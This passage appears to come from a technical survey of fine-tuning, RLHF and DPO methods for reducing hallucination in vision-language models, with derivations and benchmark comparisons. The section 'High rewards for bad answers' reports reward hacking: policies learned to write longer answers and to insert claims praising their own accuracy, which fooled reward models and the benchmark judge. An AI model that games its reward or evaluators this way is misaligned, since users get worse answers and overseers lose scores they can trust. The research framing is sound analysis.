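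In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B write detailed descriptions of random images from LLaVA's training data, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 of them. Although Qwen3-VL has a higher POPE F1 score than the original LLaVA-1.5 (88.9 against 85.9), all four fine-tuned versions scored below the original, and more data made the result worse. On AMBER, the fine-tuned models' descriptions also contained more hallucinations. In the paper's example, Qwen3-VL correctly mentions a mouse, a green glass object and a floor lamp, while the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 invents a mirror, a poster and a blue wall.

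The experiment shows that good captions from a stronger model can make a weaker one less truthful, but not why. Training only on long descriptions might by itself make a model worse at POPE's yes/no questions, and longer descriptions usually contain more hallucinations. The experiment didn't include a comparison with captions of the same length that mention only what LLaVA can see, so it can't separate the effects of length from the effect of describing things LLaVA can't see. It also used only one pair of models, with a student from 2023.

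Hallucination also has causes other than missing visual evidence. Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 would describe a clock on a wall and then correctly answer no when asked whether there was a clock. They had the model write captions for 500 photos, asked it about each object it had invented, and deleted the ones it denied. This reduced $\text{CHAIR}_S$ from 49% to 36%. The reduction is a best case because they did not ask about objects that were really there, so a model that always said no would have scored perfectly. Still, the model seems to have some visual information that it does not use when writing a caption.

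### What SFT costs

The answers are usually the expensive part, and Zhao and colleagues say that cost limited the size of OmniAlign-V. In all three datasets, models in the GPT-4 family, rather than people, wrote most of the new text, which leaves errors. Ten experts checked 500 samples from LRV-Instruction and found 85% of the answers acceptable. SFT trains on the other 15% as if they were correct.

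SFT needs only one model in memory, with no reward model or reference model, and each example takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to update the model. *PerturboLLaVA* reports that training took 264 minutes with ordinary instruction tuning and 281 with the misleading texts, while average memory use rose from 62.3 to 63.8 gigabytes. These figures exclude using GPT-4o to write the texts. For a smaller run, *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 960 examples in 18 minutes on a single A6000 processor.

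The loss of text-only ability can be large. Zhao and colleagues measured it with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of GPT-4. InternLM2.5-7B won about 28% of the comparisons, but only 4% after they turned it into a LLaVA model. Five released vision-language models scored 76% to 88% lower than their underlying language models. Some of this drop may be a change in style, since a model trained on short factual answers will do badly on a test that favors full ones.

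Replacing the roughly 40,000 text-only examples in the LLaVA training set with the same number from a better collection, Condor, raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval from 31.7% to 72.9%. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had not really lost the ability to follow text instructions. However, its score on MMVet, a test of open-ended questions about images, fell from 41.2 to 38.3.

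OmniAlign-V improved both kinds of ability, even though the mixture contained no text-only examples. On the same test against GPT-3.5, the 7B LLaVA-NeXT model rose from 29.8% to 50.1%, and the 32B model from 50.6% to 77.6%. The original language models scored 78.3% and 92.1%, so better answers about images recovered only part of the loss.

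## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model toward a chosen answer, even if that answer describes things the model cannot detect in its input. RLHF usually starts from answers the model generated and trains it toward the kind people prefer.

In the earlier example of the desk photos, 60% of the captions mention a computer mouse that the model cannot make out. Suppose a correct mention adds 0.5 to the reward, a false one subtracts 1, and leaving the mouse out changes nothing. Mentioning it earns an average of $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = -0.1$, so the model does better by leaving it out. Sun and colleagues hoped for this kind of benefit when they applied RLHF to LLaVA. The benefit depends on a reward model that can tell whether there is a mouse on the desk.

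### From comparisons to a score

Sun and colleagues first sampled two answers to each question, using a setting that adds some randomness so that the answers would differ. Workers then picked the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they were equal on that count.

The reward model is normally a copy of the vision-language model with a new output layer, which produces a single number instead of the next word. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such scores into the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

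$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and question together, and $r$ is the score. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the correct answer about the strawberry yogurt and 0.5 to the false one. The formula predicts that people will prefer the correct answer 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the correct answer's score up and the false one's down.

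Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. The formula also represents disagreement between people only as a smaller difference. If 65% of people prefer one answer, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$, regardless of who the other 35% are. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators agreed on only 63% to 73% of comparisons in three well-known text-only datasets, mostly because their preferences really differed. A single score is a poor summary of differing tastes, although agreement should be higher on whether a picture contains an object.

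### Reward minus a penalty

The policy now writes answers to new questions, and training raises the following quantity, averaged over those answers:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the policy is to write this answer than the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty on this divergence.

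Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and compare two answers with made-up values:

| Answer | Reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 8 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.7 | 2 | 1.5 |

B has the higher total score after the divergence penalty, even though the reward model scores A higher. A divergence of 8 means the policy is about 3,000 times as likely as the reference model to write A, compared with about 7 times for B. With a $\beta$ below 0.05, A would have the higher total score.

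The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from answers similar to those of the reference model, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. But the penalty also holds back real improvements, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the move was good.

### Memory and sampling

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind LLaVA-RLHF, trains a fourth model, the value model, alongside the policy, reference model and reward model. The value model predicts the reward for an answer, and PPO compares this prediction with the actual reward. In the smaller version of LLaVA-RLHF, the policy and reference model had 7 billion parameters each, and the reward and value models had 13 billion each. The total is 40 billion parameters if each model is stored separately, compared with 7 billion for SFT. To fit everything on one processor, Sun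 and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value model. Instead, it samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This saves memory but requires more sampling. *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sampled five answers per question by default. Sampling makes both algorithms slower than SFT, which only processes finished answers.

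### Giving the reward model facts about the image

Sun and colleagues built the reward model for LLaVA-RLHF from a model trained with SFT, so it probably missed many of the same visual details as the policy. In early experiments, it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. The team therefore gave it five human-written captions of each photo, both during training on the 10,000 comparisons and when scoring the policy's answers. If a caption mentions a motorcycle parked by the road, the reward model can give a lower score to an answer that describes a rider, even if it can't tell from the photo that there is no rider.

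They compared this version with plain RLHF for a policy of 7 billion parameters:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model with facts | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

LLaVA-Bench tests general answer quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. Plain RLHF raised scores on it by up to 7 points but had no effect on hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers, which the reward model scored highly whether or not they were more accurate.

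The captions may not account for all of the improvement from 1.8 to 2.1, because the version with facts also penalized long answers, as well as wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Better SFT data had already produced a larger gain, raising the original LLaVA from 1.3 to 1.8. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

Captions can only partly replace the image because they leave out most small details. A reward model that relies on them might therefore give a lower score to a correct observation that no caption mentions. The method is also limited to image collections that people have already described.

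The reward model was less useful for cleaning SFT data. When Sun and colleagues used it to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training examples, the MMHal-Bench score hardly changed. They suggest that either the filtered data still contained no examples of what to avoid, or the reward model was too weak to pick out the bad examples.

### More detailed human labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put far more work into each label in *MM-RLHF*. They selected about 30,000 questions from 10 million examples, of which 24,000 were about images, 4,000 about videos and 2,000 about safety. Strong models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the answers. More than 50 annotators, supported by eight experts, spent two months scoring and ranking the answers and writing down their reasons. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The annotators wrote a correct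 answer if all the existing ones were equally bad, and added errors to make a worse one if all were equally good. This produced 120,000 comparisons, about four per question.

An image question with long answers took more than eight minutes on average. At that rate, the 9,575 questions of this type would take nearly 1,300 hours, not counting quality checks.

The written reasons became training data for a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Its loss combines the SFT loss for writing the critique with the Bradley-Terry loss for the scores:

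$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}$$

The annotators' reasons were often brief, so GPT-4o expanded them first. Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 170 comparisons drawn from their dataset:

| Reward model | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% |
| Score only | 75% |
| Critique, trained on the original reasons | 79% |
| Critique, trained on the expanded reasons | 85% |
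| Same, but given the human critique during the test | 93% |

Better critiques clearly led to better scores on this test, but the evidence is narrow because the test has only 170 comparisons, all from the same source as the training data. On safety comparisons, the critiques did not help (66% with them, 69% without). On a second benchmark covering general questions, hallucination and reasoning, the reward model averaged 50.2 and GPT-4o 62.4. Its advantage over GPT-4o therefore seems specific to data like the paper's own.

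Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy with a form of DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The reward model only influenced how much each pair counted. With $\delta$ as the difference between the rewards of the better and worse answer, they set

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

where $\beta_0$ is 0.1 and $w$ and $k$ are adjustable. If $w$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.1 gets a $\beta$ of about 0.105, and one with a margin of 3 gets about 0.148. The purpose is to let clear-cut pairs influence training more than doubtful ones, while the upper limit keeps any pair from dominating.

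They tested three models on 27 benchmarks, covering areas such as conversation, general knowledge, mathematics, video and safety. These are some of the results for the largest model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision, comparisons won | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe behavior, average of several tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 62.3% | 69.3% |
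| MMHal-Bench, average rating | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| $\text{CHAIR}_S$ | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| RealWorldQA (photos of everyday scenes) | 66.4% | 65.8% |

The model's large gains are in conversation and safety, and the evidence that it hallucinates less is much weaker. On MMHal-Bench, its average rating rose but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed the same, so its answers probably became more informative rather than more truthful. The model also became slightly worse on the tests of high-resolution and real-world images. Zhang and colleagues note that their dataset has few high-resolution images.

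MM-RLHF also tested a replacement for the human labels. LLaVA-OneVision-7B generated eight answers to each question, a reward model ranked them, and DPO used the resulting pairs. Better reward models helped a little, but training on the human-labelled pairs worked far better. The answers in the human-labelled pairs also came from much stronger models, so this comparison does not isolate the value of human judgment. MM-RLHF provides good evidence for using carefully labelled and varied data, but little evidence about reinforcement learning.

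### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

A single preference label is ambiguous when helpfulness and safety conflict. If someone asks how to get past the security measures shown in a picture, detailed instructions are more helpful, but a refusal is safer. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a dataset, built from 32,000 prompts, with separate helpfulness and safety labels for each pair of answers. The paper cites evidence that GPT-4o labels answers as well as people do, so some of the "human feedback" may come from GPT-4o.

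The helpfulness labels train a reward model $R$, and the safety labels train a cost model $C$. The cost model also learns to give harmful answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Ji and colleagues want the highest reward for which the cost does not exceed zero, and they look for it by solving

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the policy's answers. Training alternates between the policy and $\lambda$, which sets the price of harm. While the average cost is above zero, $\lambda$ rises. Once it is below zero, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

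Suppose a detailed but risky answer has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0, and a safer answer has a reward of 1.4 and a cost of −1.0. Each answer's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the risky answer scores $2.0 - 0.1 = 1.9$ and the safer one $1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5$. At $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 1.0 and 2.4, so the safer answer is preferred. Since the constraint applies to the average cost, many very safe answers can still offset a few harmful ones.

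Training was less stable than with text-only models. Letting $\lambda$ grow without limit could make the model collapse, so Ji and colleagues capped it. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed also worked badly, and some values led to gibberish. When $\lambda$ was adjusted during training, win rates for helpfulness and safety ended up around 70% whatever its starting value.

Safety was also harder to learn from few examples. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 82% of the time, while the cost model was right about safety only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With 15,000, the cost model reached 79%.

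Ji and colleagues report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The abstract doesn't state a baseline, but in the results table GPT-4o chooses between answers from each trained model and from the same model before this training. An unchanged model would therefore win 50% of comparisons. Over five tests, the trained LLaVA-1.6-7B won an average of 66.7% on safety and 67.1% on helpfulness. These rates are 33% and 34% higher than 50%, so the reported gains probably refer to a win rate of about 67%, not an increase of 34 percentage points.

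A model's win rate for safety can rise without the model giving fewer harmful answers. GPT-4o, the judge, scores safety from −3 to 3, with instructions to give a bare refusal 0 and reserve the highest scores for refusals with detailed reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. The original model simply refuses, which is not harmful. The trained model gives a more useful answer, calling this unethical and offering advice on communication and teamwork, and the judge rates that answer as safer.

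Safe RLHF-V trains models to be both helpful and safe, but it improves safety less than training for safety alone. On the paper's own test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 95.7% of safety comparisons after PPO with only the safety labels, compared with 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V. Safe RLHF-V did improve both helpfulness and safety for all three models on all five tests.

### Reward models that compare answers

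A conventional reward model scores each answer separately. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a generative reward model, which reads two answers together, writes an analysis and then scores each one. They also trained this model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 when it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred and −1 otherwise. During policy training, the reward model compares every answer in a group with every other one in both orders, and each answer's reward is its average score.

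In the paper's example, a model is asked the flavor of a pink ice cream. An answer that simply says strawberry gets an average score of 5.0, while one that describes the color and guesses that the flavor may be strawberry averages 8.2. SFT has trouble teaching models to make clear which part of an answer is a guess, as the better answer does.

Zhou and colleagues used GRPO with different reward models on four Qwen models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. These are the average gains in points, calculated from the paper's scores:

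| Reward model | MM-SafetyBench | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 32.1 | 0.7 |
| Generative, no further training | 33.5 | 3.5 |
| Generative, trained with SFT | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| Generative, trained with reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 10.3 |

The conventional reward model produced a large gain on MM-SafetyBench but almost none on the six other benchmarks, so most of the improvement on those six came from the choice of reward model. The abstract reports an overall improvement of 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary RLHF, but the scores in the table average to a gain of about 15 points.

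The better rewards take more computation. Comparing five answers with one another in both orders takes 20 written analyses, while a conventional reward model computes five numbers. The scores are also still far from human judgment. On more than 5,000 answers rated by experts, their correlation with the human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o.

Training such a model also requires human comparisons, which are scarce for images. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) explains that multimodal comparisons are more expensive to collect because annotators have to check how text and image fit together, and that very few good multimodal reward models are public. *MSRL* (2026) tries to address this shortage by training a generative reward model in stages. The model first learns to judge answers from plentiful text-only comparisons, then from captions, and finally from the limited data with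 images. This seems sensible for general qualities such as clarity, but text-only comparisons cannot teach a reward model to notice visual details, such as a mouse missing from a desk.

### High rewards for bad answers

Training reinforces whatever responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, a problem known as reward hacking. The long answers in the LLaVA-RLHF experiments were an early example. Zhou and colleagues produced another by training both the reward model and the policy for five passes over the data instead of two. When the policy was asked to name a famous sight, its response correctly identified Diamond Head in Hawaii but also included a claim that the answer was comprehensive and met the highest standards of accuracy.

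This self-praise earned high rewards and also raised the scores given by GPT-4o, the benchmark judge. After the praise was removed by hand, the overtrained model scored lower than the normally trained one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the overtrained reward model had become worse at reading text in images and relied on the policy's claims instead of the image.

Reward hacking is hard to detect when the reward model and the benchmark's judge are both language models with similar weaknesses, because the benchmark score can rise along with the reward while the answers get worse. Human checks, or tests that count specific errors, are more likely to reveal the problem.

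A reward model is unnecessary when a fixed rule can check the answer. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that the text model DeepSeek-R1 was trained on such tasks with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, to avoid reward hacking. Sun and colleagues had similarly penalized wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A rule can check a model's count of chairs if someone has recorded the right number. No comparable rule exists for whether a long description is helpful or a warning is appropriate, so these still depend on a learned reward.

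## Direct preference optimization

In RLHF, one model learns to score answers and another learns to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which pursues the same goal without a separate reward model by training the policy directly on preference pairs. As in SFT, training needs only finished answers and a loss to minimize.

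### From the penalized reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average of reward minus KL penalty, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. For any reward, the best policy has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

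$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This expression also shows why $p^*$ is the best policy. Substituting it for the reward turns the average of reward minus penalty into $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and $p^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy is $p^*$.

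The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same image and question, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy in place of $p^*$, the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

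Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-probability ratios are +2 for the better answer and −3 for the worse one. The policy is then about 7 times as likely as the reference model to write the better answer, and a twentieth as likely to write the worse one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. At the start of training, when policy and reference are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

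Each training step raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The step is larger when the policy ranks the pair more badly. The pair's weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and 0.62 at a margin of −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight can make the model degenerate.

The original DPO paper found DPO at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue, but it tested only text models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the VLSBench experiment described earlier, PPO did better than DPO.

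### Correcting only the wrong words

Two separately written answers differ in many ways besides accuracy, such as length and word choice, and the loss does not separate these differences from accuracy. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, avoided this problem by having annotators edit the model's own answers. The annotators rewrote only the false segments in about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin. In each pair, the edited version is the better answer and the original is the worse one. The answers averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

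Most words in such a pair are the same in both answers, so the paper gives the corrected ones extra weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. If 6 of 60 tokens are corrections, they normally make up 10% of the sum. With $\gamma = 5$, they make up 36%.

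The main test was Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of 300 images. Invented objects appeared in 50.5% of descriptions from Muffin, 38.1% from LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on 10,000 human comparisons, and 12.2% from RLHF-V. People also checked 146 answers for all kinds of errors, and the share with a hallucination fell from 74.7% for Muffin to 55.5% for RLHF-V.

Part of this improvement came from fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short questions with human answers, which the team noted reduces hallucination significantly on its own. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) later measured the Muffin version with that extra training at 21.5% on Object HalBench. On those figures, about three quarters of the drop happened before any preference training. The idea of segment-level correction has nevertheless lasted, and *CHiP* uses it.

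### Preferences learned without the image

In a multimodal model, $x$ consists of an image $m$ and a question $q$. The policy's preference for the better answer then has two parts, which Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, write as follows:

$$\log\frac{p(y_w \mid m,q)}{p(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y_w \mid q)}{p(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text alone}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y_w \mid m,q)}{p(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{p(y_l \mid m,q)}{p(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{added by the image}}$$

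DPO increases the sum, no matter which part grows. In the example above, a change of 5 in the text part alone would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47. For the fridge photo, the model should learn to prefer "no strawberry yogurt" because the picture shows none. But if the better answers in the training data are usually the more cautious ones, it can learn to prefer cautious answers instead.

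In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench. This is good evidence that the images contributed nothing to DPO's gain in this case. However, the gain was small, from 2.11 to 2.28, and the test has few questions.

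Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. One uses pairs that differ only in the image. The answer is always the better one, $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is a damaged version made by random cropping:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

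If training makes the answer more likely by the same factor for both images, the margin stays at 0 and the loss stays at 0.69. To lower the loss, the model has to use the image.

The other term is an anchor, $-\log\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \delta\right)$, with $\delta$ normally set to 0. It addresses a weakness that DPO also has with text. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the better answer can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further. With $\beta = 0.1$:

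| Log-ratio, better answer | Log-ratio, worse answer | DPO loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the policy is only about a third as likely as the reference model to write the better answer. The DPO loss is the same as in the row above, but the anchor penalizes this lower likelihood.

Wang and colleagues compared DPO and mDPO on the same pairs and with the same settings:

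| Model | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| + DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| + mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| + DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| + mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

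The image pairs mattered more than the anchor. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.3% without the image pairs, and to 34.3% without the anchor. About half of Bunny's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of the eight question types, those with a false premise, where its rating rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This fits the purpose of the method, because a model can only spot the false premise by checking the picture. But the improvement on other questions was much smaller than the overall improvement.

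### Later changes to the loss

In August 2026, *Same Semantics, Different Paths* still described the imbalance between image and text as a central challenge in multimodal preference training. Several methods have built on mDPO's image pairs.

CHiP, from January 2025, combines them with finer-grained comparison of the text. Its loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

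The segment-level part is DPO with RLHF-V's extra weight on corrected words. The token-level part compares the policy with the reference model word by word instead of over the whole answer. Fu and colleagues created the rejected images by adding noise to the originals.

The CHiP paper trained LLaVA-1.6-7B and Muffin-13B on 5,000 preference pairs from the RLHF-V project. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate fell from 14.1% to 11.0% with DPO and to 4.9% with CHiP. Muffin's fell from 21.5% to 13.1% with DPO and to 6.2% with CHiP. The difference between the two methods was much smaller on MMHal-Bench, where LLaVA-1.6's rate was 43.8% with DPO and 39.6% with CHiP, a difference of four questions. Human experts saw no difference between the two on 63.5% of the items.

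Removing the image pairs from CHiP raised LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 4.9% to 9.2%, and removing the segment part raised it to 8.6%. Adding image pairs to plain DPO lowered the rate only from 11.0% to 9.8%. So most of CHiP's advantage depends on combining image pairs with the finer text comparison. Fu and colleagues also trained the vision encoder during this stage, which helped DPO slightly but not CHiP.

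Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that image pairs do not follow from the DPO derivation. $Z(x)$ cancels only if both sides of a pair have the same image and question. Two images give two different values of $Z$, which mDPO and CHiP leave out. This is a gap in the theory, but it doesn't by itself show that the training signal is bad.

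Their alternative, SymMPO, pairs each photo $m$ with a similar photo $m'$ and gives each its own correct answer, $y$ and $y'$. The model should prefer $y$ for the first photo and $y'$ for the second. Suppose one fridge contains strawberry yogurt and the other doesn't. "Yes" is then the better answer for one photo and the worse answer for the other. If $d$ and $d'$ are the DPO margins in favor of $y$ for the two photos, the new term is

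$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d')$$

If training shifts the preference between the answers equally for both photos, $d$ and $d'$ are the same, and the loss can't go below its starting value of 1.39. A general preference for "no" therefore can't lower the loss. Both photos are intact, which avoids the risk with damaged images that the model merely learns to detect the damage. SymMPO also keeps the DPO loss and the anchor, and adds a small penalty when the margins for the two photos differ in size.

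Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-question pairs, with answers that AI models had sorted and rewritten. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER, yes/no accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% | 41.7% |
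| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% | 40.2% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 42.8% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% | 44.3% |

HallusionBench tests optical illusions and errors from relying on prior knowledge. DPO did not improve accuracy on it or on AMBER's yes/no questions, while both methods that vary the image did. But DPO was clearly best at avoiding invented objects in long descriptions, and the 13B model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the AI captions used to build their preference pairs missed fine visual detail. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain DPO learned from the same captions. SymMPO's advantage over mDPO is only about two points on AMBER and seven questions on MMHal-Bench.

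PEA-DPO, from August 2026, returns to damaged images but chooses the damage more carefully. It hides a random 9% of the image, repeats this 30 times, and keeps the version that the image-text model CLIP rates as least similar to the original. The hidden part is then more likely to be something important. The version that Feng and colleagues tested also drops the reference model. With $h$ as the average log-probability per token, its loss is

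$$\max\big(0,\ 1.5 - [h(y_w, m_w) - h(y_l, m_w)]\big) + 0.2\,\max\big(0,\ 4.5 - [h(y_w, m_w) - h(y_w, m_l)]\big)$$

A pair stops contributing once its difference reaches the target of 4.5. At that point, the words of the answer are about 90 times as likely, on geometric average, with the full image as with 9% of it hidden. Few pairs will probably reach the target, since many words in an answer don't depend on the hidden part.

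LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way had an invented object in 4.3% of its Object HalBench descriptions, down from 53.6%. Its hallucination rate fell from 54% to 36% on MMHal-Bench and from 36.4% to 10.3% on AMBER. These are the lowest rates among the 7B models in the paper. The 13B model also reached 4.3% on Object HalBench, down from 46.3%. The image pairs explain little of the improvement. Without them, the 7B model's MMHal-Bench rate was 38% instead of 36%. On AMBER, 7.8% of the objects it mentioned were invented before training, compared with 2.5% after training without the image pairs and 1.9% with them. Most of the gain came from the ordinary answer pairs, the modified loss, or both. The paper doesn't report results for standard DPO on the same data, which would separate the two.

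### Answers the model would not have written

Many preference datasets contain off-policy pairs, in which the answers come from other models or contain errors that another model inserted. The worse answer in such a pair may contain an error that the policy makes only once in a million answers. Making that error 20 times less likely reduces the loss as much as making an error that occurs in half the policy's answers 20 times less likely, although a user would notice only the reduction in the common error.

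Off-policy preferred answers, like SFT targets, may describe details that the policy cannot detect. Rafailov and colleagues recommended sampling both answers in each pair from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they advised first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, which makes those answers more likely under that model.

OPA-DPO, published in January 2025, focuses on this, and the paper's title calls on-policy data the key to reducing hallucination with DPO. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, describe it as one of several methods that sample repeatedly from the latest policy during training, so that the pairs reflect the model's current errors. Liu and colleagues tested the released 7B model, trained on only 4,800 examples, and found an invented object in 6.1% of its Object HalBench descriptions.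 That was half the rate of their own DPO model, which was trained on over four times as much data. The OPA-DPO model may also say less. Feng and colleagues measured the share of objects in the images that three trained models mentioned, and OPA-DPO's was the lowest at 43%, compared with 52% for PEA-DPO.

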